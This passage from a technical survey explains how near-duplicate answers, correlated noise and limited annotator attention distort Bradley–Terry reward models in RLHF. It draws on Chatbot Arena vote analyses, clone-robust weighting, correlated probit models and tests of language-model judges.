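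10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + M) = 15/(15 + M).

With 10 type-2 phrasings this is 0.6, which matches the population, but with 100 it is 0.13. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour ideas that take longer to express, because these can be phrased in more ways. They prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration, another method that compares the model's own probabilities.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has no separate reward model, but it avoids this problem. Its reward depends on how much tuning has raised an answer's probability above its original value. If 100 phrasings split an idea's original probability, each starts with about a hundredth of it, and dividing by that starting value cancels the number of phrasings. Tuning against a separate reward model is protected too, because the original probabilities appear in its formula. In Xu and colleagues' examples, both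 methods fail only when menus have three or more answers.

### Annotators who disagree

Even with pairs and a separate reward model, near-copies matter if no single set of scores fits everyone's choices. This is common, because annotators have different tastes and one dataset may mix different instructions. For example, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include which standard the annotator was using.

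Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward then ranks answers by their average win rate. Assume plenty of data, equally many comparisons of every pair, and a network flexible enough to give each answer any score. At the minimum of L, changing one answer's score slightly has no effect on the sum, which requires that

average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

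The left side is the observed average win rate of y, and the right side is the rate that the fitted scores predict. If we count each answer as drawing with itself, the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher average win rate means a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Ranking the answers by score also gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

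An answer's average win rate depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three answers A, C, B, another 23% rank them B, A, C, and the other 32% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 45% of the time, A beats C 68% of the time, and B beats C 55% of the time. Adding a copy of B that annotators value exactly as much changes the average win rates as follows.

| Answer | Average win rate before the copy | Average win rate after the copy |
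|---|---|---|
| A | (0.45 + 0.68)/2 = 0.565 | (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.68)/3 = 0.527 |
| B | (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.550 | (0.55 + 0.50 + 0.55)/3 = 0.533 |
| C | (0.32 + 0.45)/2 = 0.385 | (0.32 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.407 |

Before B is copied, A's fitted reward is about 0.04 higher than B's. Afterwards, B's is about 0.02 higher, because A does badly against B and is now compared with both B and its copy. These gaps are small, so the change matters mainly when tuning is strong.

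In this example the copy happens to help, because 55% of annotators rank B first. But a copy of C would have widened A's lead to 0.603 against 0.550. The ranking depends on how many versions of each answer are in the data, a number unrelated to what people prefer.

If a single Bradley–Terry model describes the pooled choices, the mix of opponents cannot change which of two answers has the higher average win rate, because the answer with the higher score does better against every opponent. In the example, the odds of A over B are 9 to 11 and those of B over C are 11 to 9, so a Bradley–Terry model would have A beat C half the time. A actually beats C 68% of the time. A does better than B against C but loses to B more often than it wins, so which of them has the higher average depends on how often each opponent appears.

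In practice, each answer is compared with whatever other answers the language model wrote. A hundred paraphrases of one answer, each compared once, have much the same effect as a single answer that appears a hundred times. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common, because language models tend to give a few main answers in many wordings.

### How RLHF can assume Luce's condition and violate Arrow's

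Luce's condition applies to the fitted model, in which the odds between two answers depend only on their scores, whatever else is on the menu. Arrow's condition applies to the procedure that turns many people's preferences into those scores. The procedure violates Arrow's condition because it orders two answers by their average win rates, which depend on how each does against all the other answers.

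*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to blue, and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, the first two people rank it between red and blue, and the other three rank it last. Red now wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins 6, so the fitted reward puts red first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Green is not a near-copy of either colour, so adding a near-copy is just one way to cause this reversal, though it is easy to do by accident.

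### Giving near-copies less weight

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define when a fitting method is robust to near-copies. For any tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new answer a score within δ of its neighbour's. The definition assumes that the observed win rates equal the true ones, because even a near-copy adds useful information when data are scarce.

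They prove that the standard fit fails this test. In their counterexample, 40% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C; 30% rank them C, A, B; and 30% rank them B, C, A. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, so the failure comes entirely from pooling them. At first A has the highest average win rate, 0.545 against 0.50 for B. Adding an exact copy of C raises B to 0.547 and lowers A to 0.513. B now comes first because it does well against C.

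Developers could merge exact copies before fitting. To merge near-copies, they would have to choose a cutoff for similarity, and two answers on either side of it would get very different treatment. Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The fit then multiplies each comparison's contribution to L by the weights of both answers. For example, suppose the possible answers fill a square and the data contain three of its corners. The two diagonally opposite corners get 0.375 each, and the corner between them gets 0.25. If a fourth answer is added next to one of the opposite corners, those two answers share most of the weight that corner had. The other opposite corner's weight falls only to 0.34, and the middle corner's to 0.24.

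The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted average win rate. In the earlier example, if B and its copy each get half of B's old weight, A still averages 0.543 and B still averages 0.533, as they did without the copy, counting each answer as drawing with itself. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-copies if each annotator's rewards change smoothly from one answer to the next. LESS also discounts crowded regions, but it changes the assumed probability of a choice, whereas the weighted fit changes how much each comparison counts.

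As with LESS, developers have to decide what counts as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights depend on how developers turn text into numbers, how they measure distance, and which space of possible answers they assume. The method can also give a strange answer heavy weight, since an answer far from all the others may be the nearest one to a large part of the space.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used the language model GPT-4o mini to write descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate three groups of annotators with conflicting tastes, in the same proportions as in the proof. They made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The first used these three topics, and the second added restaurants, a near-copy of food. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had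 the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards were roughly the same in both.

Procaccia and colleagues chose the topics and tastes to illustrate the problem, and say their study does not show how common near-copies are. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may be more balanced and less distinctly grouped. Their proofs also assume many comparisons of every pair, whereas in the Paris data, as in most real data, each answer appears only once. They suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as a single option, but some groups could still be near-copies of each other.

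## Do real votes show the problem, and can the model be repaired?

Near-copies should leave a trace even in votes between two options, without anyone adding a third to the menu.

### Why votes between near-copies should be lopsided

Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or the blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that costs five cents less. Between the two buses, the commuter takes the red one 99 times in 100. Five cents hardly affects the choice between a bus and the car, so the commuter takes the red bus over the car perhaps 51% of the time. No Bradley–Terry model fits these figures. The red bus beats the blue bus at odds of 99 to 1 and the blue bus ties with the car, so by the chain property the red bus would have to beat the car at 99 to 1.

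Votes between the buses are lopsided because the random parts of their utilities cancel. A wish to avoid crowds counts equally against both, which leaves only the fare to decide. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, describe this with a multiplier k on the gap between two scores:

log-odds that i beats j = k · (s_i − s_j).

Unrelated options have k = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At k = 1.37, a 55% win rate becomes 57%, and a 70% win rate becomes 76%.

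The multiplier depends on how strongly the random parts correlate. Let each utility be a score plus normal noise with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the noise of i and the noise of j. The difference between the two utilities then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as ρ rises, so the same score gap decides more of the choices. Compared with a pair whose noise has correlation ρ₀,

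k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ)).

If unrelated options have uncorrelated noise, a correlation of 0.75 gives k = 2. The nested logit model also gives k = 2, because k = 1/λ for two options in the same nest and λ = 0.5 at that correlation.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) shows that many models of similarity, including nested logit, elimination by aspects and probit with correlated noise, share this form, in which the choice between two options depends on their utility difference divided by a distance between them. Such models do not guarantee strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if i beats j and j beats l at least half the time, then i beats l at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The discounted bus violates this property because it beats the car only 51% of the time, when the property requires at least 99%.

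### Votes in Chatbot Arena

Language models are a good test because they come in families of near-copies. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie. Its leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They excluded ties and estimated one multiplier for each kind of related pair.

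| Relation | Pairs in 2024 data | k in 2024 data (95% interval) | Implied noise correlation | k in 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 0.47 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 0.20 | 1.17 |

The multiplier rises with relatedness in the 2024 data, as the theory predicts. The correlations in the table assume that unrelated models share no noise. If the noise in unrelated models has a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible for systems trained on similar text, the three correlations become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

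Two of Meta's Llama 3 models illustrate the size of the effect. The 70-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The log-odds of a win are about 1.45 times as large in the direct votes as in the indirect estimate.

The 2025 data cover different models and include about a thirteenth as many votes. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1, but each one alone is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. They also no longer rise consistently with relatedness.

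Arena often shows new models just after launch, frequently against their predecessors, so changes in voters or models over time could produce the same pattern. Bakshi and colleagues checked this by giving every model a separate score for each week, which left the 2024 multipliers almost unchanged at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

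Voters also called ties more often between related models, in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as a third outcome in the fit, instead of discarding them, lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21, so the higher figure is partly due to how ties were handled. The other two multipliers stay at 1.23 and 1.13.

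Similarity of wording predicts lopsided votes better than similarity of meaning. In the 2025 data, wording accounts for nearly all of the family effect, but in the 2024 data the family labels still add information. Shared wording may be a proxy for something else, such as two models tending to do well on the same prompts or please the same voters. Arena's votes are not enough to separate these causes.

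### What a correction changes

Adding the multipliers barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Scores move by an average of 2.2 points on Arena's Elo scale, and no model moves more than three places.

The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. On 2024 votes held out of the fit, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the multipliers cut this to about 4%. Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points however many there were.

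It is less clear whether a correction learned on old models helps with new ones. Bakshi and colleagues froze the 2024 multipliers and used them to predict which model would win each vote between related models in the 2025 data. The predictions improved slightly on average, but the confidence interval ran from a loss about twenty times the size of that improvement to a gain twelve times its size. The frozen multipliers also tended to make the predicted odds too lopsided.

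### Does a near-copy take votes from its twin?

Arena never shows three answers, so its votes cannot test Luce's condition. Bakshi and colleagues tested it by having eight models answer 200 Arena prompts and collecting 138,400 judgements from four language models. One menu might contain answers from Llama 3.1 70B, its sibling Llama 3.3 70B and an outsider. A second menu replaced one sibling with an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's condition, the odds of choosing the outsider over the remaining sibling are the same on both menus.

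The outsider's log-odds against a given sibling were 0.10 higher on the menus with two siblings (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), so its odds rose by about 11%. If the two siblings were perfect copies of each other and all three answers were equally good, the log-odds would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. The judges therefore showed about a seventh of the full red bus effect.

Part of this shift may come from pooling prompts. Suppose two siblings each have three times the outsider's value on coding prompts and a third of its value on writing prompts, and each choice obeys the Luce rule. When all three models are available, the outsider wins 14% of coding prompts and 60% of writing prompts. Over equal numbers of each, it wins 37%, and each sibling wins 31%. If a model identical in value to the outsider replaces one sibling, the outsider wins 31% and the remaining sibling wins 37%. The pooled odds between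 the outsider and the remaining sibling therefore change, even though their odds on each prompt stay the same.

When Bakshi and colleagues compared odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, each still showed a clear shift of 0.12, and the other two showed none. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a leaderboard, because leaderboards also pool prompts. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so the within-prompt figure is the better guide to how the problem affects it.

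There is little evidence from people. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. The theory assumes this shared noise. But people's choices showed a clear red bus shift for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, where the shift was 0.40, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.69.

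### From scores for models to scores for answers

Bakshi and colleagues caution that their Arena result does not carry over directly to RLHF. Arena scores a model across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. If Arena's scores fail because they average over different prompts, a reward model may not have the same problem.

The problem could still matter because preference data often pair two answers that one language model wrote to the same prompt, and these are the closest near-copies in the data. If annotators' votes on such pairs are more lopsided for the same gap in quality, a reward model that assumes k = 1 will overestimate that gap.

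Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries that OpenAI researchers released in 2020. Pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. But the estimates were 1.02 in the training data and 1.08 in the validation data, and neither differed clearly from 1. More similar summaries had lower multipliers, the reverse of the Arena pattern. A more precise computation raised the multiplier for summaries from different model families to 1.15, which removed most of the difference between them and same-model pairs. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and these checks give little reason to favor either conclusion.

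### Learning correlations from three answers

If the Bradley–Terry model fails because it ignores correlation, one repair is to estimate the correlations. The correlated probit model does this by drawing the options' utilities from a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each option and a correlation for each pair. But *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more options, no number of choices between pairs can determine the correlations.

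If all the means are equal, for example, the difference between any two utilities is normal and centred on zero, so each option wins half the time. A higher correlation makes the difference smaller but does not change how often it is positive, so even a hundred million votes would look the same whether the two buses were identical or unrelated.

The problem remains when the means are unequal. Each pair's win rate gives one number, the gap between the two means divided by the spread of the difference. Three options form three pairs, so they give three such numbers. These cannot determine the two gaps and three spreads, which amount to four unknowns once we fix the overall scale.

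Asking for the best of three supplies what is missing. Suppose the car and two buses have equal means and variances, the car's utility is independent of the buses', and the buses' utilities have correlation ρ. The car is then the favourite with probability

P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

The car's share is 1/3 when the correlation between the buses, ρ, is 0, 0.45 when ρ = 0.9 and 1/2 when ρ = 1, so we can solve for ρ from the share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and correlations for any number of options, up to changes in scale that affect no choice. In the Oppenheimer experiment, choices from longer menus produced a wrong reward model because the researchers fitted a logit model to them. Fitting a model that allows correlation to the same kind of data can reveal which answers are near-copies.

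The number of choices needed to learn the correlations between options grows roughly as the square of the number of options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because every pair has to appear together often enough to reveal its correlation. A thousand answers form almost 500,000 pairs. In ordinary RLHF data, most answers appear once, so developers would have to predict correlations from the text or from labels fixed in advance. Bakshi and colleagues used fixed labels, and could not have estimated multipliers from pairs without them.

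Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by using a person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. In a simulation where people's tastes were strongly correlated and every item was equally liked on average, the probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The advantage nearly vanished on real data. Accuracy rose from 66% to 68% in the sushi dataset where every person ranked every item, and the two models were within about a point of each other on jokes and films. Some items are popular with almost everyone, so a single score per item already predicts most choices.

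Correlations made more difference to the choice of what to offer. The best menu of two kinds of sushi under the logit model was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The model overvalued the second tuna, just as it overvalues a second bus. The best menu under the best-of-three model was tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but pleases people who don't like tuna.

### When attention is the problem

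Correlated noise is only one reason for k to vary. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes that annotators have limited attention and that some differences are costly to notice. In this account,

log-odds that i beats j = default + β · (reward gap),

where the default covers habits such as favouring the first answer, and β measures how much attention the comparison receives. A fluent answer with a subtle error may draw with a correct one because few annotators find the error. A Bradley–Terry fit would conclude that the two are about equally good.

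Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the fitted model ranks B first.

For near-copies, the attention account predicts k below 1, because if similar answers are hard to tell apart, votes between them should be less decisive than their scores imply. The correlation account predicts k above 1, and the Arena multipliers are above 1. Leaving out ties might inflate them, because voters who can't find a difference may call a tie, which leaves only the votes of people who noticed a difference. But when Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the multipliers were still 1.19, 1.10 and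 1.06.

Limited attention may still matter for other comparisons. In a smaller set of 15,001 decisive Arena votes across 32 models, Xing measured how much of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. Xing notes that pooling prompts and voters could also cause the excess. Near-copies could too, because they break the chain property.

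Votes alone can't show how much attention a comparison received, because only the product of β and the reward gap can be estimated from them. Xing suggests also recording how long people take. In one experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Whether timing is as informative for long written answers is untested.

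### Language models as annotators

Developers now often use language models instead of people to judge answers. A judge that reads the whole menu in its prompt can respond to any change in it, so nothing in its design guarantees that the odds between two options stay constant when another is added or removed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question on the importance of family. A model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, odds of 12 to 1. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, might change these to 75% and 15%, odds of 5 to 1.

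Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested whether adding a third investment portfolio changed the odds of twelve models choosing one of the original two over the other. The third had a lower return and higher risk than either. On their index, where 1 means the odds did not change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B (equivalent to a change by a factor of about 1.2) to 0.12 for Gemma 4 (a factor of about 15). The same models almost always ranked portfolios consistently. Models with a strong bias towards a position on the list tended to have the least stable odds. Because the added portfolio was not a near-copy of either original, this suggests that the layout of the menu was a cause.

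Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran the red bus test on Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each label on a list. They added a paraphrase of the leading wrong label. The correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas the Luce rule predicts a fall to about 0.49. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it copied, though the paraphrase received about a third of the two labels' combined probability instead of half.

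Violating Luce's condition is an advantage here. Kev-4B, a model that scores each label separately and then normalises, kept the odds between the original labels nearly constant, so the paraphrase took probability from the correct label, as the red bus takes riders from the car. Jev's odds were unreliable in other respects. Adding an unrelated label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 or more, even when that label received at most 0.1% of the probability. This was somewhat above the variation between identical calls. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed nearly all of the shift, but Jev then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

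A judge's choices may not fit any single set of scores, even when it sees only two answers at a time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' choices between pairs satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the property that the discounted bus violates. Every model violated it on every dataset by more than any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain. Several rankings together predicted the choices better than one.
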